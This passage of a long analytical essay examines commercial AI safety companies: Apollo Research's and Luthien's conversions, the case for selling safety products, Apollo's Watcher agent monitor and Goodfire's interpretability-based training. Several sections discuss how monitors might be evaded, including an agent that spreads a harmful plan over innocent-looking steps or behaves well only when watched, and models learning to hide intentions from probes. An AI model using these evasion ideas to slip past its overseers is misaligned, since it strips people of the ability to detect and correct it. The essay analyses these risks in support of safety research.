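Several of these causes may have a common origin in AI progress. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more partly because of the rise of coding agents, which it takes as a sign that very powerful AI may arrive soon. Agents could therefore have created safety jobs by prompting donations, even without paying customers. A chart of agent use against safety jobs would look the same whether donors or customers funded the jobs.

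Timing is also hard to interpret because investors fund what they think is coming. If funding came before a surprise, such as Coxon's resignation, that is good evidence that the surprise didn't cause it. The same timing is much weaker evidence against causes that people in the field had predicted for years.

A proper test would compare the number of safety jobs in 2026 with the number there would have been if customers had been unwilling to pay and nothing else had changed. Nobody can observe the second number, but comparing growth across types of safety work would help. If demand from users of agents caused much of the growth, monitoring jobs should have grown faster since early 2025 than jobs in mathematical theory, which hardly anyone buys. A researcher would also have to check who paid for each job, because donors may have moved toward monitoring at the same time.

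Researchers could also follow applicants who narrowly missed out on funding. In July 2026, the charitable programme grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of the 581 projects that applied. Its reviewers had endorsed 91. If most of the endorsed projects that got nothing went ahead anyway, the grants created few jobs. The same method would work for venture capital, but investors don't publish the names of the safety companies they turn down.

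Asking people directly is easier. According to *Field Building Analysis*, 123 of the 342 people who took a 2022 course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact now work full time on AI safety, but BlueDot estimates that only 20 of those 123 would not be doing so without the course. A safety company could similarly ask its employees where they would be working if it didn't exist. Their guesses would be unreliable, but probably still more informative than a headcount.

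Sudden losses of funding may offer the best evidence. The FTX Future Fund granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, then collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The field kept growing, which suggests that other funders replaced much of the money. Customer demand hasn't yet dropped as suddenly. If a large developer abruptly stopped buying outside tests, researchers could count how many evaluators kept their jobs through other funding.

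## Why nonprofits became companies, and the argument that profit can serve safety

Apollo Research and Luthien both relied on donations at first and became companies in early 2026, even though grants for AI safety were growing. Apollo cited its customers as a reason for the change, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a broader argument that a company can earn money by reducing extreme risks from AI. If he is right, commercial demand adds to safety work as well as to safety jobs. The jobs may still appear if he is wrong, but more of the work will have little to do with severe harm.

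### Apollo Research

On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepted donations on its behalf, to become a public benefit corporation. It thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

The new company had to buy the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, which had developed it with donors' money. Apollo hired an outside firm to value that property, and the company paid the price the firm set. A lower price would have passed some of the donors' money to the company's shareholders. Apollo didn't publish the amount, so outsiders can't check it. The nonprofit's future was still unsettled in January, but Apollo said the remaining money would go to the nonprofit's mission, for example to research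 on scheming or building the field of evaluations.

Apollo's main safeguard is to reserve the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors". The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of rapid AI progress. The board had three seats at the time, so he had one vote in three. The mission directors' share would fall to one in five on a board of five, then return to a third when the sixth seat added a second mission director. Apollo mentioned no veto, so the other directors can presumably outvote them. A mission director could still make a bad decision more damaging to the company by resigning in public.

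In May 2026 Apollo Research still had a governance team, which has little to sell and was planning work on how people might hand major decisions over to AI systems. Hobbhahn also testified to the US Senate about scheming, according to a September post by Apollo. So Apollo hadn't given up unprofitable work by the autumn, despite its conversion. But it had recently raised its seed round, and donors were still paying for some of this work. Apollo will face more pressure to drop such work when it needs more money from investors and has to show them sales.

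### Luthien

Luthien was much smaller. The Manifund account of its founder, Jai Dhyani, shows about $170,000 in donations to the project, most of it from late 2025. When Luthien became a PBC a few months later, it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. It converted partly because of slow grants and the spread of coding agents, but also because Seldon Lab's second batch, which ran from January to April 2026, required a for-profit structure.

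Luthien's conversion was simpler than Apollo's. The founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so it didn't have to buy any, and they agreed with each donor separately on what to do with existing grants. The charter gives the founders extra votes and provides for a director elected by a separate "Mission Guardian" body, similar in spirit to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Luthien postponed that appointment without setting a deadline. Both founders signed pledges to the mission, but until the seat was filled, no other director was responsible for holding them to it.

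The company doesn't seem to have lasted long. By the summer of 2026, Dhyani was raising donations for Separatrix, a nonprofit project on cooperation between people and AI systems. In Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, Dhyani calls Luthien a previous project, refers to a post-mortem, and says about $30,000 left over from Luthien is funding the new work. Separatrix soon received about $205,000 through Manifund, more than Luthien had.

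Dhyani wrote in a funding application before the conversion that Luthien could fail if its controls were not useful enough to justify the expense, delay and complexity they added. Changing its legal form did not give Luthien a lasting business, whether or not this was the reason.

### What the founders' reasons are worth

Apollo announced its conversion and seed round in the same post, and invited readers to try early versions of its monitoring tools. Apollo would probably have said demand was growing quickly even if it had only expected demand to grow.

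Details that don't help a sales pitch are more informative. Apollo said it had openly considered becoming a company since its launch in 2023, more than a year before its first listed evaluation for a developer. Demand may have affected when Apollo converted, but it can't have been the source of the idea. Luthien's admission that its accelerator required a for-profit structure is also credible, because it makes the decision look less principled. The accelerator, which funds start-ups, would have required this even if Luthien had no prospective customers.

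A nonprofit can charge for its work, as Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026) points out, but it can't sell shares. Apollo could have kept selling evaluations as a nonprofit, but becoming a company let it raise money for products before they earned anything. Manifund gives a similar reason for Elicit, an AI research tool that also moved from a nonprofit to a company to grow.

Founders who choose a company over a nonprofit give up tax-deductible donations. Manifund calculates that a donor taxed at 37 percent can give 59 percent more if the gift is deductible. It argues that this matters much less than growth, and gives the example of a company form that adds a 10 percent chance of becoming ten times as large. The average gain in that example is 90 percent, which is moderately higher than 59 percent, but nine times out of ten the founder would lose the deduction and get no extra growth.

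Hobbhahn's main reason for needing so much capital is the cost of computing. He expects AI systems to do more of the work of designing tests, attacking models and checking agents, and guessed that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He thinks venture investors can supply such sums faster than donors. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution shows that donors can supply them too, so his case depends more on speed than on the amount available.

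### The case for selling safety

AE Studio, a consultancy, had already argued in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) that start-ups could bring in money and people that donors would not reach. It expected most of these companies to fail and a few to matter enormously. It suggested that founders who can't tell whether they are making progress on the whole problem of AI safety should pick a smaller problem and see what customers think.

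In 2026 Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes made a similar case in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, an essay for BlueDot Impact, but focused more on distribution. A researcher who publishes a method has to hope that somebody adopts it, whereas a company can put the method into a product that businesses buy out of their ordinary budgets. They compared AI to card payments, where a shop's terminal, the payment processor and the card network can each stop a fraud before it reaches the bank. A start-up could similarly add a check between the user and the frontier developer's model.

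Hobbhahn (2026), in *The case for AGI safety products*, gave the most careful version. By AGI he means AI that can automate safety research, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less sure that his argument holds for systems far beyond that level. His argument has four main premises:

1. Some tools are profitable and also make advanced AI meaningfully safer.
2. What customers reward is close enough to what reduces extreme risk.
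3. Tools and knowledge from today's systems carry over to more capable ones.
4. Selling to customers teaches a company things that research alone would not.

These advocates all have an interest in the conclusion. Hobbhahn runs a safety company, Mawby is building one, and AE Studio was inviting investors to hear about deals. But Hobbhahn also raises many of the best objections to his own view.

### Useful tools that may speed up deployment

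Hobbhahn's examples of products that could satisfy the first premise are automated evaluations, agent monitors, interpretability tools, simulated attacks and computer security. He excludes theoretical research because it has no obvious buyer, and most work on AI governance because it would suffer if it had to make a profit. He also excludes research that could earn a modest income but would never grow enough to interest a venture investor.

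The first premise holds only if a product reduces risk more than it increases it. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was considering building monitors, worried that a "safety monitor" might in practice just make AI reliable enough for more businesses to use. If businesses are holding off because agents are unreliable, a good monitor removes that obstacle. AI development would then be more profitable, and developers could put the extra money into stronger models.

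Apollo's own marketing lends this some support. Apollo Research (2026) introduced Watcher as a way to resolve the trade-off between productivity and safety, which presumably means customers can let agents do more. Ralston, whose fund invested in Apollo, used the same idea as a selling point. He compared AI to air travel, which billions of people use because it is safe, and warned that AI's acceleration would stall without protection against its risks. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might see that as a reason not to build the protection.

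Apollo's side of the discussion replied that monitors probably do make AI more useful to businesses, but are unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at the developers already work on full time. AE Studio made a similar argument about safety start-ups in general. One of its co-authors guessed, with no calculation, that voluntary restraint by people worried about AI slowed capabilities by at most 5 percent while probably halving progress on safety. The reply from Apollo's side also addresses money less well than technical progress, since a monitor could increase developers' revenue without giving them any ideas they could use.

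*Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the default version of Apollo Research's monitor caught 92.9 percent of severe failures in tests and missed 7.1 percent. If it did equally well in real use, businesses would have to use agents about fourteen times as much before they had more severe failures than they would have had without it. Few products increase use that much. But this rough calculation covers only failures that the monitor can recognise. If it misses one kind completely, even a small increase in use would lead to more failures of that kind.

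### Customers who don't pay for rare catastrophes

Hobbhahn regards the second premise as one of the deciding points. If market incentives are not close enough to the incentive to reduce extreme risk, he writes, safety products are "an actively bad idea", because they pull a company toward less valuable work. In that case, a safety researcher would do better to stay on a grant than to raise venture capital.

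There is a good economic reason to expect a gap. Suppose a business worth $10 billion uses agents that could, very rarely, cause $1 trillion of damage to other people. The business can lose at most $10 billion, or 1 percent of the damage, so even a perfectly informed and selfish owner would pay only about a hundredth of what prevention is worth to society. By contrast, the business will pay to stop an agent from deleting its database, because it bears most of that cost itself.

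Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, argues in *should you start a for profit ai safety org* that companies and nonprofits both adapt to whoever pays them. She says the distortion is small for nonprofits because donors usually want to improve the world, while customers mostly want something that makes their own lives better immediately. She concludes that founders may start a company but should try the nonprofit route first.

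Defenders of companies think Woods is too kind to nonprofits. Mawby and Landes argue that a research group can keep going for years by persuading grantmakers, without finding out whether anyone would use its work. They concede that nonprofits usually fail harmlessly, while a company can acquire large resources and misuse them. They also argue that a company's failure is easier to see, so others can learn from it. This is true of a company that nobody buys from, but a company with strong sales and no effect on extreme risk would look like a success.

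Hobbhahn responds to the gap by arguing that the same method can often serve both purposes. Once a team has built an accurate monitor, it can adapt it to other kinds of failure. Access controls that keep out human intruders would also restrict a misaligned AI system. A customer who pays to stop leaks might therefore fund most of what a developer needs to catch scheming, even if the customer doesn't care about scheming. This seems plausible for engineering costs, but it's less persuasive for the final part of the work, which is building and testing protection against a danger that no customer has experienced.

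Ralston concedes more than Hobbhahn does. He expects profit to drive a lot of safety work, but thinks the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence, also need public money and international cooperation. Mawby and Landes suggest the gap could also narrow because governments can require a protection more easily once companies can buy it. The demand would then come from the law, though, as with the Illinois audits.

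### Whether today's tools will work on stronger systems

The third premise matters because the systems Hobbhahn fears most don't exist yet. He expects them to be larger successors to today's models, trained in roughly the same way but on longer tasks. Since late 2024, researchers have also seen what he calls "baby versions" of previously theoretical dangers, such as models that scheme in tests. If future failures resemble these, working on current systems is useful practice for handling them.

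He calls this assumption "load-bearing" and says that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on theoretical breakthroughs should reject his case for products. AE Studio had called the same problem a serious worry two years earlier. It argued that researchers could probably detect when a method stopped working as models improved, and that some methods could be developed to keep working. In a footnote, it admitted that detection would be harder if AI improved very suddenly.

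Apollo's later research makes the premise look less certain. In its May update, the company expected future models to be much harder to align than current ones, and misbehaviour to become harder to detect as models got better at recognising their situation. Models already appear to behave better when they are thinking about oversight. A customer who sees fewer failures after installing a monitor can't easily tell whether the agent has improved or has learned what the monitor detects.

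Some tools should carry over better than others. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will become useless if the reasoning stops being legible. A monitor that checks actions has a better chance, because agents will probably keep using ordinary code to interact with other systems for longer than their reasoning stays legible, as Hobbhahn points out. Computer security depends even less on how the model works. A rule that prevents any program from reading a password file applies to an agent of any design, as long as the agent can't find a way around it.

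### What customers can teach a safety company

Hobbhahn compares AI safety to solar power, which first needed scientific insights from universities and later companies that could mass-produce panels. He thinks that in some areas of safety, market feedback is now at least as useful as traditional research. In a shorter version of the post, he writes that probably every company is working out how to use agents, and that some of the practical problems they face resemble future dangers. A monitor used by thousands of businesses would be exposed to failures that a small research team might never think to test for.

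The other advantage is faster feedback. Manifund estimates that a donor-funded group gets feedback from its funders every 3 to 12 months, while a company can learn from its sales within days. A researcher quoted in *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* says that nonprofits easily drift into work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing.

But sales measure what customers think of a product. AE Studio acknowledged in a footnote that relying on customers grounds a founder in society's perception of reality rather than in reality itself. The difference is small for a tool that stops daily annoyances, because customers notice if it fails. If a product is meant to prevent a disaster that might happen once in twenty years, a useless version and an excellent one would get the same feedback for most of that time.

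Privacy also limits what Apollo can learn and share. The commenter who was considering building monitors also noted that the most interesting failures might involve a customer's private code, which the company couldn't publish. The more customers run Watcher on their own machines to keep their logs private, the less Apollo learns from them. Apollo based its published performance figures for the latest version on its own staff's coding sessions and a dataset called SWE-chat. Customer feedback may have improved the product in other ways, but the published tests don't yet show the advantage Hobbhahn expects.

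### The record of companies with a mission

Even if all four premises hold at the start, a company can change direction later, which Hobbhahn calls "getting pulled sideways". In his examples, a company that sells safety tests to developers might find that they would pay more for tests of what a model can do, or for practice environments in which to train it. Or it might find that developers are too small a market and end up making ordinary business software. Hobbhahn worries about his own judgement here, because there is always an argument that the more profitable choice will help safety in the long run, for example because more revenue could mean a larger safety budget.

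Another commenter on his post recommended almost exactly what he fears. The commenter argued that successful founders usually change their product at least once, so a safety company should first build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more money and staff. Mawby and Landes also call mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a poor one. The commenter's plan may be good business advice, but no one can tell a company that follows it from one that has abandoned its purpose until the year is over, and perhaps not even then.

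Critics cite OpenAI most often. It started as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, according to *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*. The same post says that about half of its safety researchers left in 2024. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes OpenAI's protections at the time: a nonprofit parent in control, limits on what investors and employees could earn, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit. In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul this structure. Its protections were stronger on paper than a PBC charter or a minority of board seats, so the safeguards at Apollo and Luthien offer limited reassurance.

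The limit on earnings may even have encouraged risk. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that investors who can earn up to 100 times their money will favour plans that would return far more than that if they succeeded.

It is less clear how much we can learn about safety companies from OpenAI's history. In the same discussion, another participant first claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies building general frontier models. Others said Haize Labs and Gray Swan were doing useful work. Unlike a frontier developer, a company that sells monitors doesn't have to keep building stronger models to compete. But most safety companies are only a few years old and haven't yet faced investors who want their money back, so their better record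 is weak evidence of how they would act under that pressure.

PBC status doesn't show which founders are committed either. Manifund calls it "good but definitely not sufficient". A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, said no investor seemed to mind the company's PBC status at the seed stage. If investors don't mind it, a founder with weak commitment can adopt it as easily as anyone else.

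Hobbhahn also argues that if people who care about extreme risk don't build these companies, others will build them later and less well. He thinks that the market still has to be created, that few people outside the field understand the dangers, and that a company driven only by profit would wait for a disaster before acting. The funding records support him only in part. By the definitions used here, three of the four other companies he names as examples are AI security companies, although two of those are close calls. Investors have funded companies that make such products but have no stated mission to reduce severe risk, so a market does seem to be forming. It is unclear whether companies without that mission would do the work that customers don't ask for.

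### A monitor for coding agents

Hobbhahn considers agent monitoring the most obvious case where profit and safety align, though he wrote in January that this had not been verified in practice. Apollo has described the latest version of Watcher in enough detail to examine his claim.

The monitor checks each action in up to three stages. Simple rules approve or reject about 55 percent of actions; for example, they allow file reads by default. A cheap AI model reviews the rest and sends anything suspicious, about 6 percent of all actions, to a stronger and more expensive model for the final decision. The stronger model scores the action's severity from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the score at which the monitor steps in. In normal use, the monitor blocks fewer than one action in a thousand.

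The table lists ways Apollo could improve this product, with a rough judgement of which ones a business would pay for and which would matter if a very capable agent were working against its owner.

| Improvement | Would a business pay? | Value against extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Yes, staff notice them every day | Indirect: people keep the monitor switched on |
| Lower cost and less delay | Yes | Indirect: more actions get checked |
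| Blocking deletions and leaked passwords | Yes, the losses are visible | Some: the same blocks restrict a hostile agent |
| Catching an agent that switches off its logs | Probably, if it has a security team | High |
| Catching an agent that behaves well only when watched | Rarely, since nothing appears to be wrong | High |
| Publishing the methods for others to use | No, it may help competitors | High if frontier developers adopt them |

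The first four rows support Hobbhahn's argument. Apollo's list of dangers already includes agents that disable logging or tamper with monitoring, so a customer who wants protection against deleted files also gets some protection against loss of oversight. Apollo also distinguishes failures that damage something, such as a leak, from failures that show the agent is no longer following its instructions. It says most failures today cause damage of this kind, but expects disobedience to dominate as agents work for longer. Businesses should pay to catch some disobedience too, because an agent that starts taking major shortcuts ten minutes into a task of several hours is wasting the customer's money.

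Customers' interests and the public's begin to diverge over price. Apollo offers a cheaper version, Lite, which adds 1 to 3 percent to the cost of running an agent, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the default. Lite catches 88.4 percent of severe failures in Apollo's tests and misses about 60 percent more of them than the default does. For a business that spends $100,000 a year on agents, Lite saves roughly $2,000. Ignoring the difference in speed, the default is worth the extra money only if severe failures would otherwise cost that business more than about $44,000 a year ($2,000 divided by the 4.5 percentage points of extra protection). A business with smaller expected losses has good reason to choose Lite, but its calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the business.

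Even the visible losses are hard to price. Apollo says that security buyers struggle to make an informed choice because it is hard to estimate the loss from a bad action that didn't happen, and it is working on better estimates. Buyers who struggle to value protection against a deleted database will find it even harder to value protection against an agent that hides its intentions.

The last two rows of the table depend mostly on Apollo's mission. To measure how well the monitor catches failures, Apollo inserted 1,965 bad actions of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. This is a reasonable test for carelessness and many attacks, but a much weaker one for an agent that knows about the monitor and spreads a harmful plan over many innocent-looking steps. Testing against such an agent would be expensive, and most businesses would see no difference in the product afterward. Apollo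 says it plans to publish its monitoring research so that frontier developers can improve their own systems. Those developers are also the most likely buyers of the harder tests, since they will have the most capable agents first and already pay for attempts to get past their monitors.

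## Goodfire: what happened to a research agenda under venture funding

Goodfire has raised more money than any other safety company and has published extensively about its plans, so it provides the best record of what happens to a research programme after investors fund it. In August 2024 the company wanted to sell developers tools to look inside their models. By February 2026 it also wanted to extract scientific discoveries from models and to change how developers train them. The training plan has divided safety researchers, because some think it could ruin the tools they hope to use to check whether AI systems are safe.

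### How the stated aims changed

The founders meant to do applied work from the start. Thomas McGrath, the chief scientist, left Google DeepMind in March 2024 to start a company that would make interpretability "useful", according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. Five months later, in the seed announcement, Deng promised developers precise controls over a model's output and compared them to "brain surgery". Editing a model this way was supposed to save customers from retraining it or rewording their prompts until something worked.

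Goodfire's first product, Ember, came out in December 2024 and let programmers inspect and adjust openly available models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Longterm Wiki lists a price of $1.90 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for larger models, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran Ember at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would need 32,000 such customers to reach the $1.6 billion in annual sales that a tenfold return might require. Big customers could presumably negotiate a higher limit, but it isn't surprising that the company looked for larger projects.

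Several of those projects were in science. Goodfire announced a materials science partnership with Radical AI in July 2025 and the Mayo Clinic collaboration in September. By the time of its Series B, Goodfire described scientific discovery and "intentional design" as the two main uses for its platform. Intentional design mainly means using interpretability to control what a model learns during training.

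The idea of intentional design was older than the funding round. In Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, from July 2025, chief executive Eric Ho hoped to replace powerful but unreliable AI with "intentionally designed systems". In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he gave much the same goal as the ultimate reason for starting the company. In February 2026, Goodfire said it was beginning to put more energy into training, and McGrath published a long essay explaining why.

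### Finding a feature and turning it up

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word the model processes. A single number often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that the network has more concepts to store than numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

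One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns. If x is the list of activations and d₁, d₂ and so on are the patterns, the autoencoder looks for strengths f₁, f₂ and so on such that

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with nearly all of the strengths equal to zero. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the total of the strengths, so it has to describe each word with only a few patterns. Researchers then collect the texts in which a pattern is strongest, and often have another language model write a label for it, such as "sarcasm".

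Users can change the model's behaviour by changing a feature's strength, which is called steering. If the feature for a professional tone has a strength of 2 and the user wants 8, the tool adds 6 times that feature's pattern to the activations, and the model continues from there. Steering doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the user can undo it at any time.

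Steering has often disappointed. Goodfire built a version that chose the features automatically. An independent evaluation cited by Longterm Wiki found that this version could make a model more professional but sometimes produced less coherent text than an ordinary prompt did. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a LessWrong post, reports that steering models on reasoning problems usually breaks more answers than it fixes. A developer who can get a similar result by adding a sentence to the prompt has little reason to pay for access to features.

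Goodfire has also kept looking for better ways to read models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and co-founder Dan Balsam, covers a shift from sparse autoencoders to the geometry of activations. In autumn 2026 Goodfire's researchers argued that even single neurons are easier to read than most people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises one of their experiments on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each word. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. So a researcher trying to explain a typical prediction could ignore most of the neurons.

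But average loss is a poor measure of rare events, which safety researchers care a great deal about. If a model misbehaves in one situation in a million, removing the neurons responsible would hardly change its average loss. Testingthewaters also points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on leading developers' models, whose designs are secret.

### Looking for biology inside a model

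McGrath had used interpretability to learn from a model before Goodfire existed. He and his co-authors extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to a grandmaster. Goodfire's Alzheimer's project applied the same idea to medicine.

A version of Prima Mente's model, which was trained on epigenetic data, could predict Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's researchers examined the model's internals and found that it relied on the length of fragments of cell-free DNA, which cells release into the blood, according to Web Directions' *Don’t Fight Backprop*. Laboratories can measure fragment length directly, so other scientists can test the idea without the model.

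The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's needs testing, because a model can rely on something unrelated to the disease. For example, if one hospital supplied most of the Alzheimer's samples and stored them differently, storage could affect fragment length and the model would still appear to work. Interpretability shows what the model uses, and doctors then have to find out whether it holds up in other patients.

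The same skill could help a safety auditor tell whether a model refused a harmful request because it objected to the request or because it noticed a test. That answer would be harder to check. The Alzheimer's model makes one narrow prediction, which a researcher can compare with a diagnosis, but nobody has an equivalent record of a language model's real motives.

### A reward from inside the model

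Goodfire's main published experiment in intentional design used reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The method works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. A biography with dozens of factual claims is much harder to score, since someone has to look each one up.

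Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes a cheaper way to score the accuracy of a model's claims. Earlier research had found that a model's activations often carry signs that it is making something up, even when the text sounds confident. Goodfire's researchers collected long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, and had Gemini 2.5 use web searches to label the claims as true or false. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's activations, to predict the labels.

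One probe finds the specific claims in an answer, and a second judges whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes several possible corrections or retractions. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, score these attempts, and the scores become the reward.

The training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500, or $7 a step. If Gemini with web search had been the scorer, the same $2,500 would have paid for three to five steps.

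Goodfire tested the trained model on 999 prompts held out of training, on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and hallucinations fell by 58 percent. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer to begin with. About 35 more disappear because corrections enter the text while the model is still writing, so it doesn't build on its earlier mistakes. Corrections and retractions deal with another 12 or 13 directly, leaving about 42.

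Most of the headline reduction therefore depends on running the probes while people use the model, rather than on changes that training made to the model itself. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31 percent with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The best result also involved writing 32 candidate corrections and picking the highest scoring, though leaving out that step changed the result only slightly. Goodfire's Series B announcement presented the experiment as a success for training, but it makes at least as strong a case for monitoring, which is much less controversial.

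### Whether training spoils the test

Suppose a developer has a detector for dishonest thoughts and penalises the model whenever the detector goes off. The model might become honest, or it might learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Either way the detector stops going off, and the developer can't tell which has happened. Mowshowitz calls training against such a signal "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a question posted on LessWrong, asked whether Goodfire was doing this.

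The critics mainly worry that developers will run out of independent evidence. Developers already train models to behave well, so good behaviour in a test may only show that the training worked on the surface. The model's written reasoning can provide a further check if nobody has trained on it, and so can its activations. But if developers train on the activations too, they have nothing deeper left to inspect.

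In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath agrees that naive versions of the technique fail in the way critics expect. He proposes not fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. He gives the example of a model trained on texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate.

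Each text produces a gradient, which indicates how training on it would change the model. Goodfire's researchers compare the gradient with each feature's pattern, giving more weight to features that are active in the text. The result is a labelled list of what the model would learn from the text. In the pirate example, the list includes mathematics and pirate speech, but also accidental habits such as beginning a sentence with "So". A developer could keep the mathematics and reject the rest. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath says other algorithms can avoid this problem, and names several published methods that inspired Goodfire's work.

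A critic on LessWrong replied that choosing from such a list is safe only if the labels cover everything, because otherwise the pressure moves to parts of the model that nobody has labelled or understood. The warning seems right for hidden dangers, although incomplete labels could still be enough to remove pirate speech.

The researchers took a different precaution in the hallucination experiment. During training, they ran the probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. That model couldn't improve its score by rearranging its own activations, so it had to change what it wrote. After training, the probes worked just as well as before when the researchers ran them on the trained model itself. McGrath adds that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training.

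This is the best direct evidence in Goodfire's favour, but it covers a fairly easy case. The probes looked for factual mistakes, which Gemma had no evident reason to hide, whereas a model with goals of its own might have one. The new model could also learn phrasing that makes the frozen copy's activations look truthful when the claim is false. The researchers showed only that the same probes still worked, so training may have weakened other interpretability tools.

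McGrath proposes keeping an independent check by using different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to run on every example, so they must use little compute. For testing before release, a developer could use slower tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's internals. He concedes that many tools share assumptions about how models store information, which limits how independent they can be. He also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

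Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the research without endorsing its use on frontier models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route, so a safeguard that can be evaded may still work if evading it is harder than learning the desired behaviour. He is more worried about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because they put pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe. He also doubts that there is much of a safety test to protect yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for AI models.

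One commenter on Nanda's post disagreed about the frozen probe. The commenter expected that adjusting the model directly through a probe would mostly break that probe, whereas reinforcement learning might teach the model to think in ways that avoid many probes at once. Nanda replied that researchers should run the experiment rather than guess.

Another commenter was more worried about waiting for results, arguing that developers tend to use a helpful technique until someone proves that it causes harm. The commenter said OpenAI had to publish a paper to establish that training on a model's written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. Nanda thought the complexity of frontier training systems would delay any use of probes there. But a third participant estimated that adding a probe would take a few days at most. If so, researchers might have little time to get results before developers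 start using probes.

Work on robots suggests a different problem, which is that feature scores may not measure the right thing in the first place. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (the title refers to measures becoming less useful once people optimise for them) tested features from a sparse autoencoder as a reward for a simulated robot. The features were associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing actions by their feature scores produced much higher scores than choosing at random, but it did not make the robot more successful. The researchers didn't train the robot on these scores, so it had no opportunity to learn to evade them.

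In a more informative experiment, researchers would give a model a hidden goal, train it against one detector until that detector no longer found the goal, and then test whether a different detector still did. If so, McGrath's separation of training and testing tools would look much more promising.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The dispute matters more if frontier developers use the technique. *themanxloiner's shortform* asked LessWrong readers whether the Series B was a big deal. In the discussion, McGrath promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. A critic asked how the company could then sell to the leading developers, who openly say they are building it.

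McGrath replied that the developers "are terrible customers". There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive use of a training technique, so the contract would have to be enormous. A developer would then have a strong reason to build the technology itself. McGrath still wouldn't rule out selling to them. He thought monitoring tools were almost certainly harmless, and he said a safe way of training models would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that mattered.

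The same critic expected a frontier developer to buy Goodfire, which would avoid most of these difficulties. The critic also doubted that Goodfire would respond well to evidence of risk, citing its commercial focus and its use of non-disparagement agreements for employees. McGrath said these agreements were no longer part of Goodfire's default paperwork, and accepted that the company would lose some trust for having used them.

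The prediction of a takeover nearly came true within months, when OpenAI held talks about buying Goodfire, as The Information reported. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, relayed the report on November 16, including the price of more than $5 billion. It is unclear why OpenAI didn't go ahead. The talks had also covered a possible partnership, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's four outside assessors.

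Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata's 26,000-word essay caused a stir in October 2026 by arguing that neural networks may be much less tangled than researchers think. One example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cars and cats. The neuron had seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that appears in both.

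Other researchers were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

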